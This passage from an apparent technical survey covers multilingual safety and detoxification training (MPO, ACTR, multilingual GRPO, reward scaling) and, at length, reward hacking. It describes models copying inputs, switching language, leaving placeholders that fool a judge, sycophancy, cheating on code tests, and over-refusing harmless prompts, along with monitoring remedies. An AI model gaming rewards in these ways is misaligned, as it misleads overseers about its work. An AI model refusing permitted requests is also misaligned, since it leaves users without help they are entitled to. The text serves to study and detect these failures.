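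The paper's results for individual languages should be read with caution. Its text reports a 2.34-point improvement from training in English, but the table gives that number for Arabic and shows a 1.97-point worsening for English. The table also omits Chinese, one of the seven languages, and includes a column for Amharic, which was not one of them.

Policy-gradient training penalises bad outputs, as DPO does, so it might transfer similarly, but none of these three studies tried PPO or GRPO.

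### Tying weaker languages to a stronger one

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start from the fact that a model usually separates safe from unsafe answers more clearly in English than in, say, Swahili. Their method, Multilingual reward gaP Optimization (MPO), trains the model to separate them as clearly in the weaker language. It measures refusal of harmful requests, and no toxicity scorer or reward model takes part. The "reward gap" is the difference between two average log-probabilities per token, one for the safe answer y_w and one for the unsafe answer y_l:

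$$\mathrm{RG}=\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

For the weaker (target) language t, the model being trained supplies the probabilities. For the dominant language d, usually English, they come from the frozen reference model, so the goal stays fixed. The loss for one translated pair is

$$\big(\beta\,\mathrm{RG}_t-\mathrm{RG}_d\big)^2+\lVert h_d-h_{d,\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2$$

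Here β only scales the gap and is not the KL coefficient. The second term keeps h_d, the model's internal representation of the English prompt, close to what it was before training.

In Llama 3.1, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. Per token, the safe answer was therefore about 4.9 times as likely as the unsafe one in English, but only 1.05 times as likely in Swahili. With β at 1, the first term of the loss for a pair with these gaps is (0.05 − 1.58)², or 2.34. If training widens the Swahili gap to 1.0, this term falls to 0.34, and at 1.58 it reaches zero. It rises again if the gap widens further, whereas the DPO loss always falls a little more as the two answers move further apart.

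Zhao and colleagues translated 100 English preference pairs into six languages with Google Translate and trained every method on the resulting 700 pairs. The table gives the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests. The attack success rate is the percentage of requests that the model failed to refuse properly.

| Method | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
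|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 20.3 | 52.4 | 16.8 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 31.9 |
| DPO | 6.4 | 3.2 | 15.9 | 2.5 | 22.9 | 37.1 | 14.7 |
| ORPO | 9.5 | 2.9 | 15.2 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 21.3 | 11.5 |
| MPO | 2.2 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 10.8 | 6.0 |

DPO on translated pairs barely changed the attack success rate in Swahili, while MPO cut it by more than two thirds. MPO's results depend heavily on the choice of target. Using the Bengali reward gap instead of the English one raised the average attack success rate to 58.2%, well above that of the untrained model. A constant target of 1.58 for every pair helped only a little. For Qwen 2.5, which is strong in both English and Chinese, Chinese worked better than English as the target.

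English also became much safer, although MPO is meant to raise other languages to the English level and leave English unchanged. A β below 1 could explain some of this, because training would then target a wider gap than English had. Whatever the cause, part of the improvement isn't transfer from English.

MPO could in principle use a polite rewrite and a toxic copy as its two answers, but nobody seems to have tested this. A rewrite and a copy often differ by one word, so averaging over the whole sentence would shrink the gap between them. An insult that exists only in Amharic also has no English pair to provide the target.

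*ACTR* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. These models often reason in English even when the user writes in another language. They may recognise in their reasoning that a request is harmful and then comply with it in, for example, Nepali. ACTR trains with a GRPO-style method in six languages other than English. A judge model gives a reward of 1 if the answer takes the same stance as the reasoning, and 0 otherwise.

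The reward does not measure whether the answer is safe. Harmful reasoning followed by a harmful answer also gets a reward of 1, so the method depends on the model's reasoning already being safe. Qwen3-8B's reasoning usually was, and its attack success rate on MultiJail fell even in languages that were not in the training data, from 62.9% to 1.3% in Swahili and from 12.7% to 0.6% in Javanese. Gains for Gemma 4 12B were smaller, with the rate in Javanese falling from 10.8% to 8.6%.

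ACTR updates only the weights of neurons that seem to link reasoning to answers. In Qwen3-8B, updating the same number of random neurons lowered the average attack success rate to 1.9%, close to ACTR's 1.6%, but the resulting model refused 52% of safe requests in a separate test, compared with 6.4% for ACTR. A low attack success rate can therefore come from refusing too much.

### Training in every language

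The largest multilingual GRPO experiment so far tested reasoning. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) trained nine models on logic and mathematics puzzles, in each of 11 languages separately and in all of them together. The table shows the average improvement in accuracy, in percentage points, on the kinds of puzzle used in training.

| Tested in | Trained in the same language | Trained in English | Trained in all 11 |
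|---|---|---|---|
| French | 25.6 | 21.8 | 23.2 |
| Chinese | 27.5 | 20.5 | 23.1 |
| Bengali | 30.7 | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 18.9 | 22.6 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 17.3 | 20.7 |

For French, training in English gave most of the benefit of training in French, but for Swahili it gave only about half the benefit of training in Swahili. In each of these five languages, training in all 11 did a little better than training in English and worse than training in the language itself. This comparison is slightly unfair to the multilingual runs because all runs had the same number of steps, so each language in a multilingual run got only about an eleventh of the prompts.

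Some of the models also lost abilities that the training didn't target. After training in a single language, Qwen3-4B was on average 20.7 points less accurate on hard mathematics in the other languages, though its results on easy mathematics hardly changed. Training on English prompts mostly avoided these losses, but mixing English with ten other languages prevented only some of them. A KL penalty might have limited the losses, but Dobler and colleagues trained without one. They also ran each setting only once.

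They also compared rewards for reasoning in English with rewards for reasoning in the prompt's language. Reasoning in English raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.1 points on average, depending on the model, with the biggest differences in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. If a rewriting model reasons before it writes, a language check on only the final text would let it keep reasoning in English.

The right answer to a puzzle is the same in every language, but toxic vocabulary is local, so English training probably covers less of what a model needs for detoxification than for puzzles. For rewriting with GRPO, the most sensible default is to train on native toxic sentences in each target language that has a reliable scorer. Translated sentences are a fallback, because translated pairs did much worse than native ones in supervised training. The training data should also include some English to protect what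 the model already does well. For a language without a usable scorer, English DPO is a reasonable first step for continuation, provided that native speakers check the output.

### When scorers use different scales

Training in several languages at once usually means using several scorers, or one scorer whose scores mean different things in different languages. GRPO's normalisation corrects for these differences when toxicity is the only term in the reward, but not when there are other terms.

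Let T be the non-toxicity score that an accurate scorer would give, and suppose the scorer for one language returns aT + b instead, with a above 0. With toxicity alone, the advantage of output i in its group is

$$\frac{(aT_i+b)-(a\bar T+b)}{a\,\mathrm{std}(T)}=\frac{T_i-\bar T}{\mathrm{std}(T)}$$

where T̄ is the group's average. Both a and b cancel. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, as the ACTR formula does, so the cancellation is slightly inexact when the scores in a group barely differ.) It works because all the outputs in a group answer one prompt and normally share a language. A program that normalised over a whole multilingual batch would lose this protection.

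Adding a similarity term changes the result. With the reward λ(aT + b) + Sim, the difference from the group's average is

$$R_i-\bar R=\lambda a\,(T_i-\bar T)+(\mathrm{Sim}_i-\overline{\mathrm{Sim}})$$

The offset b still cancels, but a now multiplies λ. Dividing by the standard deviation can't undo this, because it scales both terms equally. If a scorer's scores span only a quarter of the proper range, toxicity gets a quarter of the intended weight relative to similarity.

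As an example of the effect, the table gives the GRPO advantages of the four rewrites of "Only an idiot would close the library on Sundays" with an accurate scorer (a = 1) and a compressed one (a = 1/4).

| Rewrite | λ = 1, accurate | λ = 1, compressed | λ = 5, accurate | λ = 5, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | +1.18 | +0.63 | +0.79 | +1.18 |
| Near copy | −1.03 | +0.42 | −1.70 | −1.31 |
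| Off-topic | −0.95 | −1.72 | +0.64 | −0.59 |
| Word deletion | +0.80 | +0.67 | +0.27 | +0.73 |

At λ = 1, training with the compressed scorer makes the near copy more likely, even though it still contains "idiot". At λ = 5, the compressed scorer works well, but the accurate one makes the off-topic sentence more likely. Training makes both the near copy and the off-topic sentence less likely only when λ is between about 0.5 and 1.9 with the accurate scorer, and between about 1.9 and 7.6 with the compressed one, so hardly any value of λ suits both languages.

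Multiplying the terms instead of adding them reverses the problem. The reward becomes (aT + b) · Sim, which expands to a · T · Sim + b · Sim. If b is zero, a cancels. If b is positive, it acts as an extra reward for similarity. With a = 0.25 and b = 0.75, the near copy would score 0.78, compared with a group average of 0.66, so training would again favour it.

Rescaling a scorer's outputs can't correct a wrong ranking. If a scorer gives a higher score to a rewrite that keeps a local insult than to one that removes it, the worse rewrite gets the higher advantage under any positive scale a and any offset b. Rescaling doesn't cancel random errors either. If a scorer's range shrinks to a quarter while its errors stay the same size, the errors become four times as large relative to the real differences. Checking the ranking in each language therefore has to come before adjusting scales.

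### Correcting the scales and balancing the languages

For a scorer that ranks well, two reference points are enough to correct the scale. A team can take toxic sentences and their human rewrites in each language, and calculate the average non-toxicity score of each set. If S is the raw score, the corrected score is

$$T'=\frac{S-m_{\text{toxic}}}{m_{\text{rewrite}}-m_{\text{toxic}}}$$

where the m terms are the two averages. A typical toxic sentence then scores 0 and a typical rewrite scores 1 in every language. Outputs more toxic than the average original get a negative score, so a reward that multiplies the terms needs a floor at 0.

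In the nine-language dataset, the gap between these two averages was 0.774 in English and 0.457 in German, so the German scale is about 59% as wide. Instead of correcting the scores, a team could set a separate λ for each language, so that λ = 5 in English would become about 8.5 in German. For a weighted sum, this is equivalent to correcting the scores, because b cancels.

This calculation assumes that the originals are equally toxic in both languages. If the German comments were milder, the scorer may be accurate, and raising λ would overweight toxicity. Native speakers can check this by rating a sample from each language on the same scale. Dividing each term by its own standard deviation within the group, as MO-GRPO does, removes a without reference sentences, but it can magnify small scoring errors, as GRPO's own division does.

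Because GRPO gives every group advantages of about the same size, a language's influence on the model depends largely on its share of the prompts. Of the toxic sentences that Moskovskiy and colleagues collected in four languages, 51% are Russian and 14% are French, and sampling in proportion to size would keep that mix. Equal sampling would give each language 25%, but training would go through the French sentences 3.6 times for each pass through the Russian ones. As a compromise, sampling in proportion to the square root of each language's sentence count would make 37% of the prompts Russian and 19% French, with just under two French passes for each Russian one.

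Equal numbers of prompts don't guarantee equal learning, because a language whose outputs nearly all fail provides few useful comparisons. Dobler and colleagues addressed this by generating puzzles from templates, starting with easy versions and making a type of puzzle harder once the model had solved more than 70% of its last 32 attempts. A detoxification run could do something similar in its weaker languages by starting with sentences that contain one obvious insult and adding harder ones as the rewrites improve.

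## How the generator games the reward, how it shows and what limits it

Correcting the scales and balancing the languages changes how much each part of the reward counts, but doesn't add anything the reward fails to measure. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve its purpose. It doesn't require intent. If the generator writes text that the scorer overrates, training makes that kind of text more likely, and after enough steps it can dominate the outputs.

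The generator can game a detoxification reward in six ways. Researchers have seen some of them in toxicity training and others only in related tasks. The rest are predictions based on how the reward works.

### Off-topic or empty politeness

If the reward is a weighted sum of non-toxicity and similarity, a gain in non-toxicity can offset a loss of meaning. During training, non-toxicity then rises while similarity falls, and outputs for different inputs start to resemble one another. An easy way to detect this is to count how many outputs share their first five words. Multiplying the two terms or setting a similarity threshold removes most of the incentive to sacrifice meaning. This failure is expected, but no published detoxification run seems to have ended in off-topic text.

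A polite rewrite can also stay on topic but lose the criticism. "Closing the library on Sundays is a bold decision" shares most of its words with the complaint about the library, so its similarity score may stay high. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) presents a benchmark for Chinese rewrites that keep the writer's intent and emotional tone. The reward could include a similar check by using a sentiment classifier to compare the output with the input. This check should penalise a switch from negative to positive but allow the output to be less negative, because removing an insult usually softens the tone.

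### Copying the input

Copying works for the generator when the scorer rates the original text too highly, which happens more in some languages than in others. In the nine-language dataset, Dementieva and colleagues found that unchanged copies had a joint score J of 0.061 in English, 0.089 in Spanish and 0.287 in German. The German score is 39% of the score for human rewrites, compared with 9% in English, so a generator that stopped editing would lose much less in German.

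Zogaj and colleagues documented this failure in a related task, where a model they trained to mislead translation systems drifted towards minimal edits. In detoxification it is expected rather than observed. The sign is a growing share of outputs that copy the input, with average similarity above that of human rewrites and little change in non-toxicity. The count of copies should ignore capitalisation and punctuation, since a copy with one comma removed is still a copy. The remedy is to cap the similarity term in the reward at the level of a typical human rewrite.

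### Refusing

Refusals in toxicity training came from the training data in the Singlish experiment and from the starting model in English rewriting. When Yu and colleagues put five example rewrites in the prompt, Llama still refused to rewrite 213 of 671 sentences. They mention no refusals by the models that had supervised training before GRPO, so starting with supervised training seems to be an effective remedy.

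A zero reward for refusals works only if the training program can recognise them. A list of English phrases won't catch an Amharic refusal, so each language needs its own list or classifier. Models sometimes refuse in English when the input is in another language, and checking that the output matches the input language would catch those refusals.

### Dropping content

The generator can game the reward by omitting content, because a shorter text has fewer places for toxicity and an embedding may barely change when a name or a date is removed. When it continues a prompt, the generator can omit a whole subject, such as the marginalised groups discussed in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*.

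The most extreme case comes from a related task, proposing scientific ideas. *Debate as Reward* (2026) trained a model to do this and used a language model as the judge. The generator began to write a template with placeholders where the explanation and answer should have been. The judge could see the abstract of the real paper, so it filled in the missing idea itself, found that it matched, and awarded full marks. Average reward stayed near zero for six epochs, then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by the eleventh. The researchers discovered the problem by reading outputs with full marks, and fixed it by changing the judge. In detoxification, a judge that sees a human rewrite next to an almost empty output could make the same mistake.

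Useful signs of reward gaming are the ratio of output length to input length and the share of names, numbers and identity terms that the rewrite keeps. A program can reject outputs that are far too short before any judge scores them. It shouldn't require the rewrite to keep every word, because some of those words form the insult.

### Hostility in mild words

"Closing the library on Sundays is what we've come to expect from people like you" is contemptuous but contains no rude word. Yu and colleagues report that their English models handle such implicit toxicity poorly, which they attribute to a lack of implicit examples in the training data. The classifier in their reward was trained on the same data, so it would seldom penalise such sentences.

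This shows that some toxicity remains after training. Training could plausibly also make veiled insults more common, but that hasn't been tested. The automatic logs may not reveal the problem, because the non-toxicity score approaches its maximum either way. Native speakers who read a sample would notice the insults, and a second scorer with a broader definition of toxicity might too. The remedy is to add veiled insults to the scorer's training data, along with blunt but civil criticism so that the scorer doesn't learn to penalise all disapproval.

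The scorer will also need updating. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024) notes that people who learn a platform's moderation rules can express the same hateful content in neutral-looking terms, and recommends retraining classifiers often. It also warns that a dishonest user could use a detoxification tool to make toxic text pass a classifier. Yu and colleagues recommend human oversight of deployed systems because of a similar risk.

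### Switching language or spelling

A scorer can overrate text of a kind it handles poorly. Language drift has been documented in Llama 3.1 after English-only DPO to reduce toxicity, although the training data didn't reward it. Drift towards spellings that the scorer handles poorly is expected but not documented. A program can check for it by converting a sample of outputs to standard spelling and scoring them again. If their toxicity scores rise, the unusual spelling had lowered the scores, and the reward should be calculated from the standardised text.

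The clearest measured case of a generator switching languages for a higher reward is in translation. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese or Chinese. The reward was the sum of a readability score and BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality.

With ordinary GRPO, Llama 3.2 3B began to answer in English when asked for Japanese. One output restated the English source in simpler English. It scored 0.99 on a readability measure meant for Japanese and 0.57 for quality, a total of 1.56. A Japanese translation of the same passage scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for quality, a total of 1.09.

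In the Chinese experiment, again with Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers used an automatic language identifier to count wrong-language outputs on the WMT24 translation test set. The tool recognised 851 of the test set's reference sentences as Chinese. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The win rate is how often GPT-4o-mini preferred a model's translations to the original model's.

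| Method | Quality (BLEURT) | Not in Chinese | Win rate | Not in Chinese, with language penalty | Win rate, with language penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.69 | 14.7% | 50% | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.62 | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.60 | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.71 | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

More than two thirds of the GRPO-trained model's outputs were not in Chinese, yet its readability score improved. The model trained with MO-GRPO wrote in the wrong language less often than the original model.

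### How MO-GRPO rebalances the reward

GRPO normalises only the total reward, which lets the most variable term dominate. Ichihara and colleagues calculate each term's influence as the correlation between that reward and the advantage. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, and training almost ignores the less variable one. MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

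$$A_i=\sum_{k}\frac{R_{k,i}-\mathrm{mean}(R_k)}{\mathrm{std}(R_k)}$$

Here R_{k,i} is reward term k for output i. Both correlations in the example become 0.71.

This gives the four library rewrites advantages of +1.01 (faithful rewrite), +0.68 (word deletion), −0.80 (off-topic sentence) and −0.89 (near copy). Unlike ordinary GRPO's advantages, these are the same for every λ and for both the accurate and the compressed toxicity scorer from the previous section.

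MO-GRPO gives every term equal weight, which Ichihara and colleagues say may be wrong when one goal, such as safety, matters more than another. They tested it with only two rewards in language tasks and used no human raters. In a separate instruction-following test, where one reward favoured long answers and the other penalised them, training with MO-GRPO barely changed the Llama model's score on either. They count this as a success because the model sacrificed neither reward.

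The division itself may not be essential. The model also didn't exploit the reward when the researchers estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and kept them fixed. The important factor was a sensible scale. With a Japanese model under GRPO, increasing the group size from two samples to six lowered the quality score from 0.67 to 0.64 and raised readability from 0.77 to 0.87. Larger groups provide better comparisons, but they also make the model exploit a badly scaled reward more efficiently.

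The language penalty was a simpler fix. The researchers gave a very bad readability score to any output that the language identifier didn't recognise as Chinese, which cut GRPO's wrong-language outputs from 68.7% to 1.2%. The win rates with the penalty were nearly equal. This is probably the more important result for detoxification, because BLEURT at least scored the English answers lower, whereas a multilingual similarity model can give a wrong-language rewrite the maximum score. If the toxicity scorer also overrates the rewrite, both reward terms will favour it and rescaling them won't help.

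### Over-optimisation

Training against an imperfect scorer can go on too long even when the generator finds no single dramatic exploit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the measured reward lowers the true reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Consulting people at every step would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, called the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of English answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, and then trained a generator with PPO against a proxy. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell.

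They measured how far the generator had moved as d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. The gold reward closely followed

$$R_{\mathrm{gold}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where a and b depend on the proxy. (They call the coefficients α and β, but their β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4, and is back to zero at about 55. Larger proxy models had a smaller b. At b = 0.4, the peak would be 1.79, at a KL divergence of about 20.

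Part of the problem is noise. Picking the output with the highest score favours outputs that the proxy overrates by chance. If the scoring errors are independent of the real differences between outputs and have a quarter of their variance, and both are normally distributed, 80% of a measured improvement is real on average. This noise makes progress look better than it is but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the generator reaching text unlike anything in the proxy's training data, where its scores are less informative.

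The experiment used general English instructions and one model in place of human judges, so its numbers don't transfer to toxicity. The curve would probably have the same shape for a toxicity scorer, but nobody seems to have measured it in any language.

Methods that train directly on preference data, such as DPO, also suffer from overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences stand in for the gold reward. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

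### What β does to an exploit

The closed-form optimum from the section on DPO gives the effect of the KL penalty on an exploit. Suppose the reference model writes a certain exploit with probability p₀, and the exploit's reward is Δ higher than that of every other output. Its probability at the optimum is

$$p^*=\frac{p_0\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{1-p_0+p_0\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}$$

The table uses p₀ = 0.0001 and Δ = 0.5.

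| β | Factor e^(0.5/β) | Exploit's share of outputs | Increase in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 0.12% | 0.0006 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 1.5% | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 69% | 0.34 | 5.7 |
| 0.025 | 485 million | 99.998% | 0.50 | 9.2 |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 turns a rare exploit into the usual output. A reward lead of 0.5 is also easy to get. With λ = 5, as in Yu and colleagues' reward, it only takes a scorer that underestimates the exploit's toxicity by 0.1. A starting probability of 0.0001 gives little protection either, because a run with 220,000 outputs would produce the exploit about 22 times even if training never made it more common.

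At β = 0.1 the exploit adds only 0.007 to the average reward, so nobody would notice it on a graph of averages, but it would be obvious among the highest-scoring outputs.

The KL penalty slows hacking by penalizing every departure from the reference model, including good ones. If the rare output were an excellent rewrite instead of an exploit, with the same starting probability and reward, every number in the table would be the same, so a β high enough to suppress the exploit would also suppress the rewrite.

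Gao and colleagues also found that when they varied the penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the generator had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result could depend on their settings.

The calculation assumes that rewards have a fixed scale and that training reaches the optimum. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so teams using it should choose β by monitoring training.

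### Which other remedies work

The most direct comparison of remedies is in English and doesn't involve toxicity. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies on three known exploits: abandoning a correct answer when the user objects (sycophancy), padding answers, and cheating on programming tests. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

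| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Answer length (tokens) | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA) | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

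Every remedy reduced all three exploits, but all except ARA also removed much of the helpfulness that PPO had added. The researchers were testing their own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

**A second scorer kept out of training** can reveal reward hacking but doesn't prevent it. Cao and colleagues used Perspective API both as the reward and to measure the result, so their English test couldn't reveal text that exploited Perspective. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024), which also tested English, took its reward from a classifier trained on public toxicity data and measured the result with Perspective. Reinforcement learning methods still generally had the lowest toxicity, so their gains weren't limited to the reward classifier's scores.

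Small changes on a second scorer mean little. When Yu and colleagues raised λ from 5 to 7, non-toxic outputs fell by five sentences out of 671, which could be chance.

A second scorer helps only if its mistakes differ from the first scorer's. In many languages the available classifiers share training data, so they will probably miss the same insults. A classifier trained on other data, or a judge model of a different kind, is a better choice. Using the second scorer to choose among dozens of checkpoints is also best avoided, because that selection gradually exploits its errors too.

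**Scorer ensembles.** Averaging several reward models cut sycophancy by 18 points in the table, but had the lowest helpfulness of the methods that used PPO. An average can still hide an exploit. If one toxicity scorer rates a veiled insult at 0.98 for non-toxicity and another rates it at 0.30, the average is 0.64. Using the lower score would penalise the insult more, but it would also keep every false alarm and so penalise more harmless dialect and identity terms. An ensemble makes sense in a language with two or three good scorers that differ, but few languages have them.

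**Retraining the scorer.** In the table, retraining worked better than averaging, although Beigi and colleagues retrained on exploits that a separate model had deliberately searched for. A detoxification run would instead use high-scoring outputs labelled by native speakers. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b · d · log k to the final gold reward. With b = 0.5 and d = 2.72, four rounds would add 1.9, more than doubling the peak in the earlier example. This is a projection, not an experimental result, and it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.

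Retraining also requires labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A toxicity classifier that already works should need fewer new examples, but a few dozen labels won't fix a weak one. The team should keep the old scorer and run both the old and new scorers on a fixed set of texts, because the reward can jump when the scorer changes even if the generator hasn't.

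**Early stopping** needs no extra training, and there is evidence that a KL penalty acts like stopping earlier. It does need a trustworthy measure of true quality, because the training reward doesn't show when quality peaks. It also suits gradual decline better than sudden failure, since a weekly check would catch a gradual decline but could come too late for a collapse. Beigi and colleagues found that true performance peaked early and then declined on the length task, but collapsed on the programming task soon after the model learned to cheat.

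### Auditing methods from 2026

In the first stage of ARA, a model called the Hacker learns to get high rewards from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection, and a small classifier called the Auditor learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The second stage is ordinary training with an adjusted reward. The Auditor estimates how likely an answer is to be genuine, and the reward is multiplied by that estimate raised to a power. The reward model gave genuine and exploitative answers almost the same average score (0.91 and 0.89), whereas the Auditor gave genuine answers 0.89 and exploitative ones 0.21. With a power of 2, a reward of 0.90 would become 0.71 for a typical genuine answer and 0.04 for a typical exploit.

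ARA's multiplication needs positive rewards, as does the product of toxicity and similarity scores. Multiplying a negative logit would raise the reward of flagged outputs. ARA also needs access to the scorer's internals, which rules out hosted services. An Auditor trained on one exploit didn't always detect another. Detection transferred well between sycophancy and padding, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77, but the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 between either of them and code cheating. An Auditor trained on English exploits might therefore miss those in Hindi.

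In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead audit a model after training. They train a scoring model to tell the trained model's answer apart from four answers by the original model, so the score captures what training changed. They then split the score into separate features and look for those that are unusually strong in known examples of hacking. Further training can penalise these features.

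One test of IR3 measured excessive refusals, which are also a problem in detoxification. After PPO on a reward for harmlessness, the model refused 23.4% of harmless prompts. A KL penalty reduced this to 18.2%, and the best version of IR3 reduced it to 8.2%. Refusals of harmful prompts rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

IR3 needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of reward hacking. If every language needed its own examples, covering six kinds in nine languages would take at least 5,400. IR3 also works only for kinds of hacking that somebody has already recognised.

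Neither study tested multilingual toxicity. Both methods are worth trying in one language that has a good open-weight scorer, but a team with limited time would learn more by having native speakers read the highest-scoring outputs.

### What to log during a run

All of these measures should be calculated separately for each language. If the share of wrong-language outputs is 2% in each of nine languages and then rises to 50% in one of them, the overall share rises only to 7.3%, which is easy to overlook.

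A fixed set of about 400 inputs per language, kept out of training, is enough to detect substantial changes. If a failure affects 5% of outputs, a rise of 5 percentage points is about three times the sampling error. The same program should first process the starting model's outputs, because that model also sometimes copies, refuses or changes language. The thresholds below are suggestions, since no study has tested them for detoxification.

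| What to log in each language | What it can reveal | When to pause the run |
|---|---|---|
| Each reward term separately | One term rising at the expense of another | Total reward rises while similarity or fluency falls at three checks in a row |
| Non-toxicity from a second scorer | Text that exploits the reward scorer | The reward scorer improves at three checks in a row while the second scorer gets worse |
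| Share of outputs in the input's language and script | Language drift | The share falls 5 points below the starting model's |
| Toxicity before and after standardising the spelling | Drift towards spellings the scorer reads badly | The gap between the two scores keeps growing |
| Share of copies, ignoring case and punctuation | Copying | Copies rise by 5 points while non-toxicity stays flat |
| Share of refusals | Refusing | Refusals rise by 5 points, or any refusal gets an above-average reward |
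| Length ratio, and names, numbers and identity terms kept | Dropped content | Median length falls below half of the input's, or identity terms disappear more often than other nouns |
| Share of outputs with the same first five words | Empty politeness | One opening appears in more than 5% of outputs for unrelated inputs |
| KL divergence and average reward | A newly discovered exploit | Either one jumps suddenly after a long flat period |
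| The 50 outputs with the highest reward, read by a native speaker | Hostility in mild words, and unexpected exploits | Several outputs get high rewards for the same trick |

For continuation, the rows on similarity and copying don't apply. A relevance score and the share of very short answers can replace them.

Some divergences are harmless. Average similarity should fall a little when a generator that used to copy its input starts removing insults, and a second scorer's results can fluctuate by a few sentences. During a pause, the team should read the outputs and end the run only if readers confirm an exploit. They can then return to the last checkpoint without the exploit, correct the reward and continue training. Raising β instead would make the exploit rarer, but the reward would still favour it.

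## Judging whether toxicity fell in each language

Training logs help a team decide when to stop a run, but they can't establish that the finished model is less toxic, because many of the figures come from the scorers whose ratings the run was optimising. In a convincing evaluation, the team uses a scorer kept out of training, compares the model with very simple methods, and has native speakers rate a sample of outputs. The team also reports results separately for each language and checks what the model got worse at.

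The best evidence on how such evaluations work comes from the PAN competitions of 2024 and 2025. In 2024, native speakers' rankings of the systems often differed from those from automatic metrics.

### When the scorer has already taken part

A scorer can shape a system's outputs even when it isn't the training reward. SmurfCat, the team that used ORPO in 2024, generated several rewrites of each sentence and kept the one with the best scores from the STA and SIM models. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) reports that PAN used those two scores in its automatic ranking. It also reports that ToxiCleanse RL, the PPO system by Najafi and colleagues, took its reward from the toxicity classifier that PAN had supplied. A high STA is therefore weak evidence of lower toxicity for both systems.

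In 2025, Dang and D'Elia sampled three rewrites and chose the one with the highest J. Calculating J requires a human rewrite of the same sentence, which a moderator wouldn't have for a new comment. Any score obtained this way would therefore be too high as an estimate of performance in real use.

### The two rankings of 2024

PAN's automatic ranking used 600 toxic sentences in each of nine languages. Seventeen teams then entered the human evaluation, in which crowd workers rated rewrites of 100 randomly chosen sentences per language. Workers qualified by answering at least 65% of the training and exam questions correctly, a fairly lenient threshold.

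To judge toxicity, raters saw the original and the rewrite in random order and chose the more offensive one. The rewrite scored 1 if they chose the original, 0.5 if they chose neither, and 0 if they chose the rewrite. Raters also answered yes or no to whether the rewrite kept the original's meaning. For fluency, the rewrite scored 1 if they rated it at least as fluent as the original. PAN multiplied the three scores, as in the automatic J.

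This procedure measures improvement over the original, so replacing a slur with a milder insult can earn the maximum score. It also makes scores near 0.5 hard to interpret. An unchanged copy would probably score 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, since neither text is more offensive. PAN didn't have raters score unchanged copies, but 0.5 would have beaten one of its baselines.

The table compares some of the results. Delete removes words on a list of toxic terms. Backtranslation translates a sentence into English, rewrites it with ParaDetox's BART model and translates it back. English sentences need no translation, so for them it is the same as using the BART model alone.

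| System | Automatic J, nine languages | Human J, nine languages | Automatic J, English | Human J, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.608 | 0.851 | 0.711 | 0.885 |
| SomethingAwful (mostly prompted Llama 3 70B) | 0.431 | 0.774 | 0.522 | 0.864 |
| SmurfCat (mT0 with ORPO) | 0.523 | 0.741 | 0.602 | 0.832 |
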